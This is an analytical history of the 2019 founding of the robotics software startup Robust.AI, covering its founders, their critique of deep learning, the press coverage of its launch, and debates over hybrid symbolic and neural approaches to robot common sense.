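# The founding of Robust.AI in 2019

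## The founders and how the company began

Five founders, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the psychologist Gary Marcus, announced the California robotics company Robust.AI in June 2019. They planned to build a "cognitive engine", general-purpose decision-making software that would help robots handle unpredictable places such as building sites and homes. The founding drew notice because Brooks and Marcus were two of the best-known critics of deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, and were basing the company on the claim that deep learning was not enough by itself.

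### Four terms

Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on examples until their outputs match the desired ones. Marcus explained the procedure in Flagship Pioneering's *Brittle, Greedy, Opaque, and Shallow*, a 2019 interview that he and Brooks gave to the editor Jason Pontin. A network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Engineers feed it a picture labeled, say, "dog" and compare its output with the label. A procedure called back propagation then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After enough pictures, the network labels new pictures of dogs correctly without being given a definition of a dog. The main mathematics dates from the 1960s and 1970s, but the technique became widely used only around 2012, when researchers had cheap data and fast graphics processors.

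Symbolic AI programs represent facts and rules explicitly and draw conclusions by manipulating them. Given the rule that a room with a stove is a kitchen and the fact that a particular room has a stove, the program concludes that the room is a kitchen, and anyone can see why. Symbolic AI dominated the field from the mid-1950s until the late 1980s, as Crowe noted in *Robust AI building common sense toolbox for robots* (2019), a report for the trade site The Robot Report.

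Common-sense knowledge is the stock of everyday facts that people take for granted, such as that beds belong in bedrooms. A hybrid approach combines deep learning with symbolic representation and reasoning. Henrik Christensen, another of the founders, gave Crowe an example that covers both. Suppose a deep learning program cannot decide whether an object is a bed or a couch. If the robot is in a living room, the object is probably a couch, and if it is in a bedroom, probably a bed. The network does the seeing and the stored fact breaks the tie. (A studio flat would give this particular rule trouble, which is one reason the "probably" matters.)

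### The five founders

Brooks, who became Robust.AI's chief technology officer, joined the MIT faculty in 1984. There he developed behavior-based robotics, which builds robot behavior from simple links between sensing and action, without a detailed central model of the world. According to the dates in MIT CSAIL's online biography, *Rodney Brooks*, he directed MIT's AI laboratory and its successor from 1997 to 2007. He also co-founded iRobot, maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and was its chief technology officer from 1990 to 2008.

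His next company, Rethink Robotics, sold factory robots designed to work safely beside people. It closed on October 3, 2018, ten years after it started and eight months before the Robust.AI announcement. University of Waterloo's *Systems Design Professor Featured In Forbes Article about Robots + AI* (2019) grouped it with Jibo and Anki, two other robot startups with strong teams and plenty of money. All three collapsed within about a year, which the article attributed to the difficulty of joining software to moving hardware. After that, a company that sold only software may have looked attractive.

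Marcus, the first chief executive, was a cognitive scientist at New York University. In his early research he used children's errors such as "breaked" and "goed" to test whether the mind applies rules as well as storing examples. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), nearly two decades before Robust.AI was founded, he argued that an account of the mind would have to integrate neural networks with symbol manipulation. He had also tried a version of this hybrid in business with his startup Geometric Intelligence, which mixed several techniques, including probability-based and evolutionary methods. Uber bought the startup in December 2016 to form the core of a new AI laboratory. Marcus ran the laboratory only until March 2017, which gave him little time to show what the mixture could do inside a large company. He stayed on as a special adviser. Fortune's *Head of Uber's Artificial Intelligence Labs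 Steps Down After Four Months* (2017) counted four months from the laboratory's creation, while Crowe counted three.

The other three founders were less famous, but their work was closely relevant to the plan. Mohamed Amer, the chief science officer, came from SRI International, a research institute in California. According to the company's October 2020 press release, *Robust.AI Raises 22.5 Million*, he led projects there on machine common sense and on explainable AI, the attempt to build systems whose decisions people can inspect.

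Anthony Jules, the chief operating officer, had held the same post at Redwood Robotics, which Google acquired in 2013. According to RoboBusiness' *Anthony Jules*, he then headed product and program management for the Everyday Robot project at Google and X, its laboratory for speculative ventures. He later became chief technology officer of Formant, which makes software for running fleets of robots. Of the five founders, he had most recently dealt with businesses that might buy robot software.

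Christensen held a chair in robotics at the University of California San Diego and directed its Contextual Robotics Institute. He kept the professorship, and the 2020 release listed no executive title for him.

### The case against deep learning alone

Brooks and Marcus told Pontin that deep learning is brittle, greedy, opaque and shallow. They spoke to him at the Palo Alto offices of Playground Global, the investment firm that housed the startup.

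Brooks illustrated brittleness with a road sign. Researchers had shown that a few pieces of electrical tape, at critical positions on a stop sign, could make the algorithms in self-driving cars read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign, whereas a person still sees a stop sign with tape on it. People often asked Brooks how a system could mistake a red sign for a white one. He answered that the color reaching a camera or an eye changes with the lighting. Human vision corrects for the change, an ability called color constancy, but networks trained on photographs had not learned to do this.

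Greed here means the need for large amounts of data. Marcus pointed out that a program can learn to translate between English and French from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. The same technique fails for English and Swahili without a comparable set of texts. It also does badly when it has only a dozen observations of something that keeps changing, which is often all a robot has in an unfamiliar house.

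Brooks used "opaque" to mean that the system gives no explanation for a decision. He said that people can rationalize their own thought processes. A rationalization may not be the real cause of a choice, but others can at least question the person who gives it.

As for "shallow", Brooks noted that the "deep" in deep learning refers to the number of layers, about three in the 1980s and sometimes more than a hundred by 2019, and not to depth of thought. Marcus compared the technique to a sophisticated form of correlation. His example was DeepMind's system for playing Atari games. It was very good at Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, but it played badly when the paddle was a few pixels higher, because it had learned statistics of the screen and had no concept of a paddle.

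These complaints do not all have the same solution. Built-in knowledge could plausibly reduce the amount of data a system needs, and people can at least read an explicit rule. Brittleness is harder to fix. Color constancy is part of perception, and adding a fact to a database cannot supply it. A reasoning layer might flag a speed limit as senseless at a crossroads, but only if another part of the system has correctly recognized the crossroads. The examples also come from image recognition, translation and a video game. Except perhaps for the self-driving car, none of them involves a robot failing at its work.

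Neither man dismissed deep learning. Brooks called its gains undeniable and singled out speech recognition as a big jump. But he objected to the assumption that similar jumps would follow on schedule, because he thought the next improvement needed new ideas and that those turn up every few decades. Marcus went further and said that machines were no closer in 2019 than in 1959 to understanding a three-way conversation like the one they were having. Within a few years, language models built with deep learning could follow such conversations. The company's bet concerned a separate question, whether robots would gain as much from the same methods.

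### An odd pairing

Brooks's published work made him an unlikely partner for anyone who wanted to bring symbols back into robotics, because he had made his name arguing against their use.

Brooks criticized machines like Shakey, a mobile robot built in the late 1960s by SRI, where Amer later worked. Shakey's computer turned camera images into logical statements about the room, and a planning program used them to work out a sequence of actions. Shakey succeeded in bare rooms with carefully lit walls and large painted blocks, and Brooks attributed its success to those conditions.

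Such robots were based on the assumption that intelligence works on symbols, with perception supplying them and a general reasoning program manipulating them. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks called this assumption fundamentally flawed. He argued that no single symbolic description of a scene serves every purpose. A program that has to reach some bananas needs to know about boxes and what is above what, while one that has to judge whether the bananas are rotten needs different information. He also pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that move and sense well, but comparatively little time to add language and expert knowledge, and concluded that reasoning is fairly simple once the rest is in place. He thought a robot does not need a detailed internal model because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and complete, so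 the robot needs to sense it in the right way and often enough.

Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks, although none of its behavior modules sent messages to any other. A laser-based can finder steered the body until the arm faced a can. The arm's program monitored the wheels and started the arm reaching when they stopped turning. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could also hand Herbert a can, because the robot stored no expectation about where cans come from.

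Brooks accepted partial models, each tied to a task, but many readers took him to be saying that robots need no representation of anything. *Intelligence without Representation*, a 2020 retrospective named after his 1991 paper, reproduces a passage in which he complained about this reading. Toto, a later robot from the same laboratory, built a map of landmarks and used it to find its way. The map was spread across many small processes and contained no symbols. Brooks rejected a general model at the center and, at the time, any compromise. In 1991 he denied the rumor that he privately thought a hybrid was necessary. He was also scathing about a ten-year project to enter an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge into a computer by hand, arguing that the system had no body and no situation to give the entries meaning.

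Marcus wanted an approach much closer to the one Brooks had attacked. He later illustrated his view in Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021) with the example of a car that appears to float. Because he knows that cars don't float, he would attribute the sight to random noise, using top-down knowledge to correct bottom-up information from the senses. Herbert could not store such a fact because it had no concept of a car, or even of a can.

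The two views are more compatible than the slogans suggest. In the 1990 paper, Brooks observed that symbolic research had achieved sophisticated reasoning in impoverished settings, while his own robots did simpler things reliably in messy ones. He called the two approaches "somewhat complementary" and left open whether combining them would be more powerful. He also wrote that a careful connection to sensors and motors supplies the constraints that make symbols useful. His objection was to symbols without such a connection, and Robust.AI's plan arguably addressed it. Christensen told Crowe that plenty of people were already working on navigation and gripping, and that the company would add a reasoning layer on top.

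The two men also agreed that a machine should not have to learn everything from scratch. Axios' *Teaching bots how the world works* (2019) placed the whole team among those who want machines to start with some basic concepts about the world. Brooks fits that description only loosely, because the behaviors his laboratory built into Herbert by hand were reflexes and contained no concepts.

Brooks's earlier views still conflict in part with Marcus's. To apply the bed-or-couch rule, a program has to name the object and the room and keep track of which room it is in, but in 1990 Brooks thought it a mistake to demand named, typed objects from perception. His position then and Marcus's cannot both be right as general theories of intelligence, though they can coexist in a plan for building a product. Deep learning may have helped make them compatible. Brooks's old objection was partly practical,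 because he doubted that computer vision would ever produce descriptions good enough to reason with. By 2019 neural networks were labeling photographs well, so a symbolic layer would finally have had something to work on. This is a guess about his thinking, as Pontin did not raise the old papers with him. Marcus told Crowe only that the two had "bonded over our skepticism" and were converging from different points on what had gone wrong in AI.

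### Two accounts of the beginning

In June 2019 Marcus traced the company to *Rebooting AI*, a book he wrote with Ernest Davis and published later that year. He told Crowe that while writing about the limits of AI, he realized that robotics was a good platform for some of the hardest problems in cognitive science. Once he had decided that his next business would be in robotics, he immediately turned to Brooks. MIT Technology Review's brief on the launch, *AI mavericks want to build a better brain for industrial robots*, referred readers to the book.

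Winn's November 2026 profile for MIT News, *Helping robots fit into the human workplace*, instead begins with Brooks and Jules. They had met at MIT in the 1990s, when Jules was a graduate student and their laboratories were on the same floor. In 2019 they ran into each other at a robotics conference, and Brooks said he was thinking of starting a robotics software company. He compared the product to a video game engine, the ready-made software on which many studios build their own games. Winn names only these two as founders.

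These accounts are mostly consistent. Marcus could have approached Brooks first, and Brooks could then have mentioned the plan to Jules. The timing is tight but possible. The company announced itself on June 5, 2019 with Jules on the team, so the conference must have taken place in the first five months of the year. The accounts also describe much the same business, since Christensen spoke in 2019 of licensing an "AI layer" to many companies. They differ slightly on the product, which Winn describes as an engine for training robots and Marcus described in 2019 as one that would help robots make decisions.

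The two lists of founders differ. Crowe named five within days of the launch, in an article that opens with a photograph of them together, and the company named the same five in its 2020 press release. Those records should outweigh the shorter list in a profile written seven years later. The shorter list matches the people still leading the company in 2026, after changes in leadership. Loyalty to MIT does not explain the omissions well, because Marcus also earned his doctorate there.

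It is harder to say whose idea the company was. Marcus remembered taking a robotics venture to Brooks, but in the later account Brooks already has a company in mind when he meets Jules. The two men may have been moving toward the same plan separately. Both accounts rely on people describing their own part in events. Whose idea came first affects how to read the founding pitch. In Marcus's telling, the company began as a way to test a theory about what AI lacked. Brooks proposed to Jules a tool for robot makers, which could succeed or fail whether or not the theory was true.

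## The June 2019 announcement and its press coverage

Axios broke the news of Robust.AI in the first week of June 2019, in an article by Kaveh Waddell. Christensen told roboticists about the company on Thursday, June 6, during a keynote at a trade conference in Boston for which more than 1,500 people had registered. *Robotics Summit & Expo 2019* (Demaitre, 2019), a guide to the day's program, listed his talk for 8:50 a.m. He added the company's launch to a talk advertised as being about the US National Robotics Roadmap, a document in which experts from business, universities and government set research goals every few years.

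Robust.AI had probably existed formally for less than three weeks when it was announced in June 2019. Playground Global, its main investor, gives May 17, 2019 as the founding date on its jobs site. The same entry lists Jules as the only founder and San Carlos as the location, whereas reports from 2019 list five founders and Palo Alto. The entry also describes products from 2022, so the date may come from the company's registration and the other details from its later circumstances.

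The founders had already divided the jobs, with Marcus as chief executive. Christensen was the only founder without an executive title, but he made the announcement in Boston and supplied most of the commercial details the press reported.

### The business plan

Those details come mainly from Crowe, who interviewed Christensen and Marcus for The Robot Report and published his article on June 12. Robust.AI planned to write decision-making software and license it to other companies, which would run it on their own robots. The founders had not worked out whether a customer could buy exclusive rights. The question mattered because a robot maker that pays for exclusivity wants to keep the software from its competitors, while Marcus was promising a general-purpose tool for many industries.

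They had not chosen a market either, and were talking to many businesses before deciding. Christensen thought construction, manufacturing and last-mile delivery to customers' doors were sensible places to start. He thought home robots, including ones that look after elderly people, would probably come "much later" because their profit margins are very small. The list he gave Crowe did not include warehouses, but the company's job advertisement mentioned them.

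The order of the markets only partly matches how Marcus presented the company elsewhere. He told Waddell that package delivery to any doorstep and elder care at home needed robots that could think for themselves. Delivery was among the early candidates, but elder care belonged to the market Christensen had put last.

Robust.AI planned to begin with existing datasets for each market and build its own later. The only possible supplier Christensen named was iRobot, which had a lot of data on home layouts. He said the founders had talked to its chief executive, Colin Angle, about "possibly" using some of it. Angle was easy to approach because he had been Brooks's student and had started iRobot with him. But floor plans of houses would be little help on a building site, and Christensen named no source of data for construction, delivery or factories.

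Playground Global led the seed round, the company's first major outside investment, with other investors who were not named. Crowe could report only that the sum was "substantial". The total in the company's later press release, *Robust.AI Raises 22.5 Million*, includes $15 million from a new round in 2020, so all earlier funding, including the seed round, came to about $7.5 million.

Christensen wanted a prototype within 12 months. A team of 15 to 20 people would build it, and the company was hiring for seven posts. Playground also provided office space in Palo Alto for the same 12 months, which helped settle the location. The founders had considered Boston, but most of them lived on the West Coast.

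These numbers are at least consistent with one another. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, a reasonable guess for Silicon Valley, a team of that size would cost between $3.75 million and $5 million a year, and the early money would last 18 months to two years. That would be enough time to finish a prototype on schedule and use it to raise more money, with some room for delay.

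### How the press told it

Waddell presented the launch as part of a dispute in AI over whether machines should learn nearly everything from scratch or start with some basic concepts. He wrote that robots had become good at repetitive factory work but were likely to struggle in an unfamiliar home or on a busy sidewalk. His outline was fair and gave general readers a reason to care about a company with no product. But he quoted only supporters of built-in concepts, Marcus and Peter Barrett, a co-founder of Playground Global. Barrett, who called the return of symbolic ideas "absolutely necessary", had just put his firm's money into the company. Axios identified him as an investor, so readers could take his interest into account.

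The dispute was also less stark among people who built robots. Demaitre's guide lists Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving car company Cruise, as the speaker after Christensen. Vogt was to explain the benefits of giving cars detailed maps and "other priors", and he acknowledged in his abstract that there was a debate about this. A map is much simpler than common sense, but a large robotics company was already giving its machines knowledge in advance, without having to take sides in an argument about the nature of intelligence.

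The Next Web's *5 of the smartest people in AI teamed up to make awesome robots* (2019) focused mainly on the founders' fame. The article relied on Waddell's report and on the company's job advertisement, which promised "an industrial-strength cognitive platform" and called it the first of its kind. It cautioned that AI startups were "a dime a dozen" and that neither criticism of the status quo nor talent would be enough. According to the article, the plan to combine deep learning with symbolic AI would make the difference. It explained this in two sentences and gave no reason to expect the combination to work, beyond remarking that the current approach seemed to be bogging down.

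The Next Web also wrote that the company intended to create robots, although the advertisement it quoted was about a platform for them. Vanian (2019) made much the same mistake in *The Next Generation of Robots Will Be Powered By Artificial Intelligence*, a Fortune newsletter, when he condensed a TechCrunch report into a paragraph. The difference matters because a company that makes robots has to pay for hardware, as Rethink Robotics did until it closed, and competes with the manufacturers that Robust.AI hoped to have as customers.

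MIT Technology Review published only a brief, but it contained the most useful reservation in any of the coverage. It noted that Marcus was promising a cognitive platform for all sorts of robots, "although he hasn't said exactly what this will entail". The brief still ended by agreeing with Marcus and Brooks that existing AI would take robots only so far. It also called the product a "robot operating system". This was confusing because Christensen's reasoning layer was different from the Robot Operating System, free software that many roboticists already used to pass messages between a robot's components.

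Crowe had the most detail and access. As he told his readers, his publication ran the conference where Christensen made the announcement, which may partly explain his warm tone. He called the founders an "all-star team" that was up to the challenge. But he also wrote that the problem was extremely difficult, that having such a team did not guarantee success, and that the hybrid approach would be controversial because many researchers considered symbolic AI antiquated.

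Crowe presented the case for that view only through Marcus, who said that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, dismissed the older methods as old-fashioned, like combustion engines. Marcus answered that he had never called deep learning useless and that the company would use it as "one tool among many". He also thought deep learning was so overhyped that there could be another "AI winter", when funding and interest dry up. Instead, investment in deep learning grew enormously over the next seven years, and much of the progress that followed depended on it.

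According to one sentence in Crowe's article, Robust.AI argues that deep learning alone "is enough to move the needle". The word "not" is evidently missing, since the rest of the article, including the quotations from Marcus, contradicts this.

### Who was missing

None of these reports quoted an independent researcher, a rival or a possible customer. There was also less original reporting than the number of articles suggests. The Next Web built on Axios, while Vanian took his paragraph from TechCrunch, as did Cole (2019) in *What's New In Robotics?*, a weekly digest from the robot-gripper manufacturer Robotiq. The TechCrunch passage in Cole's digest calls the product an "industrial-grade cognitive platform", and Crowe used the same phrase. No report explained what would make a cognitive platform industrial-grade. The phrase closely resembles the wording of the job advertisement and presumably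 came from the company.

No openly hostile article turned up among the launch coverage. The closest thing to contrary evidence was in Vanian's newsletter, which led with another startup, OSARO. The San Francisco company sold software that helped robots pick up objects they had never encountered, using reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trial and error. The Japanese equipment manufacturer IHI was already using the software in warehouses to move items such as water bottles and toothpaste into bins. OSARO was therefore already in roughly the business Robust.AI wanted, selling intelligence for robots to a company that made hardware. Marcus and Brooks could reply that a warehouse is a fairly controlled place and that they had never denied learning could work there. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how far such systems would spread before a hybrid one was ready.

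In the same newsletter, Vanian also quoted John Smith, an AI manager at IBM, who had told Reddit users that deep learning was not the answer to building machines as capable as people. Smith was talking about AI in general and did not mention symbols or Robust.AI, but his comment indirectly supported the founders. It suggests that doubts about deep learning were more respectable in 2019 than they would seem from a story about two mavericks.

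The most surprising omission from the coverage was a quote from Brooks, though every report named him. Of the founders, his participation most needed explaining, given his old hostility to symbolic AI, but readers heard about the hybrid approach from Marcus and Barrett instead. Eleven weeks later, MIT Technology Review's profile of Brooks described his early robots and the symbolic researchers they had annoyed, and reported that he still thought a truly intelligent machine had to engage physically with the world. It gave the new company one sentence, as a startup that would develop "software for a range of robots", and did not mention that the software was supposed to involve symbols.

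### What readers had to go on

The launch coverage contained no demonstration, customer, benchmark result or technical paper. Cole's digest also included a report based on more evidence, by a Modern Machine Shop journalist who had visited Veo Robotics, which was developing a system to make ordinary industrial robots safe to work beside. The journalist watched the system running on robots from familiar brands, named the safety standards that recognized its approach, and reported that a commercial version was due by the end of the year. Veo was further along, and it would be unfair to expect as much from a company that had existed for a few weeks. Seed investors routinely back people before there is anything to test, but they can question the founders at length and spread the risk over dozens of companies. It is odd that journalists, who could do neither, wrote with similar confidence on the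 same evidence.

Their confidence rested partly on the founders' impressive careers. By 2019 iRobot had sold 25 million robots, so Brooks plainly knew how to get machines out of a laboratory and into people's homes. At Rethink Robotics, he had also built well-known robots that too few customers wanted. Neither company had sold a general-purpose reasoning system to other manufacturers, so their records were weak evidence of whether one could be built. Having five experts made the company more likely to hire well and avoid elementary mistakes, but it didn't show whether symbols would help a robot on a building site.

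The reporting also treated the critique of deep learning as support for Robust.AI's approach, which did not follow. MIT Technology Review could be right that existing AI would limit what robots could do, and Robust.AI could still fail. Larger networks and more data might fix the shortcomings, or some third method might, or nothing might for decades. A hybrid might also work in principle but cost too much to adapt to each new workplace. Readers needed evidence about the company's solution itself to favor it over these possibilities. Even a modest trial would have helped, such as running the same robot in an unfamiliar building with and without the reasoning layer and counting its mistakes.

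Robust.AI could not have run that trial in June 2019 because it had not built the layer. Christensen's timetable had the prototype due in about June 2020, so outsiders had one specific promise to check.

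## What the cognitive engine was meant to do

Robust.AI said little about how the cognitive engine would work, and most of what it said in 2019 is in Crowe's interviews. Christensen's reasoning layer would use both deep learning and symbolic AI and sit above a robot's existing navigation and gripping software. It had to suit any industry with changeable surroundings, because the company hoped to license it widely. In a delivery robot, for example, the existing software would steer around a parked bicycle, while the engine would decide what to do about a locked gate.

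Marcus did not want to copy the human mind. He told Crowe that people have terrible memories and that it would be foolish to build machines like that. His aims for the company were fairly modest. In an interview about *Rebooting AI* on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 25*), he would not promise human-level intelligence any time soon. He hoped for robots that were noticeably more flexible and reliable than existing ones, and perhaps for one that was safe in a home, though not a full robot housekeeper.

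By October 2020 the plan sounded bigger. The Robot Report's *Robust.AI closes Series A funding to continue developing cognitive engine for robots* (2020) described a software stack for building "semantically aware robots", and Marcus now spoke of overhauling the stack. "Semantically aware" presumably means that the robot treats a stove as a stove, which may be hot, and not just as an obstacle of a certain size. Adding a layer is a much smaller job than an overhaul, but a layer can reason only about what the software below it reports. If the navigation program reports only an obstacle 60 centimeters wide, a layer with common-sense knowledge still can't identify it as a stove. The founders may have found that they had to rebuild more than they expected, though none of them said so.

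Neither description explained how facts would get into the engine or what would happen when a stored fact contradicted the neural network. Christensen's example of the bed and the couch shows why the second question matters.

### A bed or a couch

In the example, a network's output leaves it unclear whether an object is a bed or a couch, and the robot uses the room to identify the object. Christensen gave no numbers, so those below are only illustrative.

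Suppose the image favors "bed" by 55 to 45, and couches are 20 times as common as beds in living rooms. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds from the room by the odds from the image:

20 × 45/55 ≈ 16

The combined odds are about 16 to 1 for a couch, a probability of 94%. The network alone rated the wrong answer slightly more likely, and adding the stored fact corrected the error.

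Now put a real bed in the living room and give the robot a good view of it, so that the network favors "bed" by 95 to 5. The same knowledge gives:

20 × 5/95 ≈ 1

This time the network was right and nearly certain, and the stored fact has turned its answer into a coin toss.

The rule still helps on average, because on these figures only one in 21 of the beds and couches in living rooms is a bed. But it makes its mistakes in unusual homes, and Axios reported that unusual situations, or "edge cases", were the startup's "singular focus". One of the jobs Marcus mentioned in the Axios report was looking after an elderly person at home. The rule does harm in such a home if the family has moved a bed into the living room for a grandparent. A well-designed robot would look again or ask someone when the odds were even.

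Multiplying the odds also assumes that the object is either a bed or a couch, and that the network's scores are calibrated, so that it is right about 95% of the time when it reports 95%. The scores must also reflect the image alone. A network trained on far more pictures of beds than of couches will already favor "bed", and an engineer would have to correct for that first. The network may also have learned to use the background. If a television in the picture has already raised the score for "couch", adding the room counts the same evidence twice.

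The robot also has to identify the room it is in. Suppose it assigns an 80% probability to the living room and 20% to a bedroom, where the 20-to-1 ratio is reversed. In the first case, the probability of a couch then falls from 94% to about 73%. If the robot identifies bedrooms mainly by their beds, the reasoning becomes circular.

This is only a small part of symbolic reasoning. A table of how often each object appears in each room would be enough for this, and a program could fill it in by counting. Symbolic systems can also chain different facts together. Christensen told Crowe that a Roomba in a bedroom should know what the neighboring rooms are, and that a kitchen probably contains a refrigerator. A robot that also knew milk is kept cold could work out where to go when someone asks for milk.

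Chaining might even explain the grandparent's bed. Given that the bedrooms are upstairs and that one resident can't climb stairs, a program could conclude that a bed in the living room is quite likely. The frequency table can't support that conclusion unless somebody has counted beds in homes like that. This is about the best argument for the engine the example offers, but it assumes that someone has supplied the facts about stairs and that the program can pick them out from everything else it has stored.

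### Marcus's research program

*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) described a much more ambitious kind of reasoning and proposed a research program for the whole field. Marcus published the long paper on February 17, 2020, with Robust.AI as his affiliation. The paper is not a design for the company's engine, since it specifies no product and many of its examples concern language, but it shows what the chief executive thought a dependable machine would need.

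His central claim was that such a machine has to take in information, build an internal model of the situation from it, and reason about that model before acting. He noted that much of robotics already worked this way, apart from some systems that learned to grasp objects directly from examples. He divided what was missing into four parts.

Marcus used a toy problem to argue for the hybrid architecture. A simple neural network learns from pairs of binary numbers in which the output copies the input, so 0010 gives 0010 and 1000 gives 1000. All the training numbers are even, so they end in 0, and the network learns to make the last digit 0 whatever the input. It copies a new even number such as 1110 correctly, but for 1111 it typically answers 1110. An ordinary program avoids this mistake by using a variable, a placeholder that can stand for any number. The instruction "output x" works for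 every x, including new ones. Such a program doesn't learn, however, so Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with programs that use variables.

The example shows a weakness in one type of network, but symbols are not the only fix. A network built to treat every digit position alike can apply what it learned about 1s in other positions to the last digit. Marcus acknowledged that people could patch this particular problem. His broader evidence included an experiment in which seven-month-old infants heard patterns such as "la ta ta" and recognized the same pattern in new syllables. He also pointed to working hybrids such as Google Search and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which played worse with its neural networks alone.

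A hybrid needs something to reason with, so the second part is large-scale knowledge, much of it abstract and causal. Marcus asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to complete a sentence about a tea kettle with its lid on. Water can come out of such a kettle only through the spout, but one of GPT-2's answers was that it would come out of "the top half of the kettle". With Ernest Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue, Marcus had written general axioms about objects, space and containers, for example that a closed container completely surrounds an inner cavity. He preferred such axioms to having engineers type in a fact about kettles. A robot with these axioms could perhaps work out how to pour from a kettle it had never seen, even one with a hidden spout.

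Marcus was describing a hypothetical robot, and he qualified the claim with "perhaps." He knew of no system that could learn such axioms, and attempts to write them by hand had been discouraging. The largest, Doug Lenat's CYC, began in 1984 and took thousands of person-years. Marcus conceded that most people who had heard of it considered it a failure. He proposed building in only a starting framework for time, space and causality, and letting the machine learn most of the rest. As evidence that built-in knowledge helps, he cited early work by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. LeCun's network recognized handwritten digits more accurately when he built in the assumption that a shape stays the same wherever it appears in the picture.

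CYC did better on the third part, reasoning. Lenat had shown it working through the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, in which Juliet takes a potion that makes her seem dead. Using everyday rules, such as the rule that a dead person does not have to marry anyone, CYC could infer what the characters would believe and do. Marcus called this an existence proof that a machine can reason subtly over rich knowledge. But people had first translated the story into formal logic by hand, and a kitchen robot would have no one to do this for its surroundings. Marcus suspected that reasoning was less of a bottleneck than getting the right information to the reasoning system.

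The last part would supply that information. A cognitive model is a running record of who and what is present, what they are like and how they change. In Marcus's example, a child is alone in a room at noon with a closed jar that contains a cookie. At 12:05 the jar is closed and the cookie is gone. Anyone can infer that the child opened the jar, took out the cookie, ate it and closed the jar, but not whether the eating or the closing came first. The example is also a good reply to Brooks's old slogan that the world is its own best model, because a robot that arrives at 12:05 cannot sense what happened earlier, however often it inspects the room.

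Marcus's evidence was mainly the failures of systems without such records. Given a prompt in which six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-2 put the number at seventeen. Google's chatbot Meena gave the same band as its favorite and its least favorite. He wrote that expecting cognitive models to emerge from ever larger collections of text was "like waiting for a miracle". This part of the paper has aged worst, because much larger language models now answer such questions routinely, and their developers got there mostly by the route he advised against. Researchers still disagree about what goes on inside the models.

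In the paper, Marcus also described linking abstract knowledge to real situations, efficiently and at scale, as "essentially an unsolved problem", yet Christensen's prototype, which was meant to link knowledge to real situations, was due about four months later. A startup can succeed by solving a narrow version of such a problem, and a table of rooms and furniture might have been useful, but it would not have been the general-purpose engine described in the announcement.

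### The objection from learning at scale

Many AI researchers thought the whole direction was wrong. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had made their case in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), less than three months before the company's launch. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into machines. This approach is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method overtakes it by using more computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Sutton gave similar examples from Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

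He concluded that designers should build in only methods for discovering things and leave out their own ideas about space and objects, because the real world is endlessly complex. Marcus wanted to build in a framework for those same subjects.

Hinton's comparison with combustion engines, as Marcus reported it, shows that an eminent researcher was hostile to hybrid AI systems, but it is not much of an argument. Sutton offered a historical pattern that others could check. In the 2020 paper, Marcus added that Hinton had called European investment in hybrids a "huge mistake", and wrote that he knew of no recent work in which Hinton explained his reasons at length.

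Marcus replied, as he had to Crowe, that deep learning is one tool among many. In the 2020 paper he added that Sutton's examples came from closed problems, such as games and labeling pictures, whereas common sense has no fixed boundaries. The distinction was reasonable at the time, but conversation also lacks fixed boundaries, and the later success of language models at conversation counts against his argument.

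Brooks (2019) had already answered Sutton on different grounds in *A Better Lesson*, published six days after Sutton's essay. He argued that learning systems still depend on human ingenuity, which moves to designing the network, choosing the training data and writing the labels. Image-labeling networks succeed partly because their designers built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks also wanted to take computing's power use into account. He estimated that a human brain needed 20 watts and a self-driving car's computers about 2,500, and warned that many small robots could not supply that much power.

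Brooks was right that some human knowledge always gets built in. But the assumption that objects can appear anywhere is part of a network's wiring, and no program looks it up or reasons with it as a fact. His reply, which did not mention symbols, therefore supports built-in structure in general but gives no particular support to symbolic AI.

Sutton and Marcus also both cited Go as evidence for their views. For Sutton, it showed the power of search and learning. Marcus counted AlphaGo as a hybrid because it searches an explicit tree of possible moves. They could both be right, since a program can manipulate symbols without containing much human knowledge about its subject. Sutton's objection therefore barely weakens Marcus's case for a hybrid architecture, but it is a serious problem for his plan to include a store of knowledge, which Robust.AI needed to deliver the common sense it promised.

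### Robots that learn common sense

Robotics is a hard test for Sutton's view because robots have nothing like the internet's supply of text to learn from. The companies trying to apply his view to robots make much the same promise as Robust.AI did. Fortune (2026) reported that the startup Skild wants to build a single "brain" for any robot hardware. Its co-founder Deepak Pathak expects that the first company to deploy many robots will win, because those robots will collect the missing data. He and one of his investors expect robots to reach industrial sites first and homes later, an order Christensen would have recognized. These forecasts come from people with a stake in the outcome and don't show that the approach works.

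Better evidence comes from vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. In 2025 the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence published results for one called π0.5. Robots running it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were absent from the training data, and they put dishes in the sink without anyone having written a rule that dirty dishes belong there. The training data included pictures and text from the web as well as recordings of robots. Leaving out the web material made the robots worse at handling unfamiliar kinds of objects.

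This is very close to the common-sense knowledge in Christensen's examples, and a robot can evidently acquire much of it without a hand-built store of facts. But the robots did not always succeed, and tidying tests knowledge of where things usually go more than reasoning about exceptions. A network trained on thousands of ordinary living rooms could misjudge the grandparent's bed for the same reason as the frequency table.

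The model also generates its next step in words, such as an instruction to pick up a plate, before it produces the movement. A defender of hybrids could call those words symbols. Marcus had allowed for this in 2020, when he wrote that a successful network might turn out on inspection to be manipulating symbols, and that this would be a victory for both sides. That might be true scientifically, but it would have done little to help a company that planned to sell the symbolic part separately.

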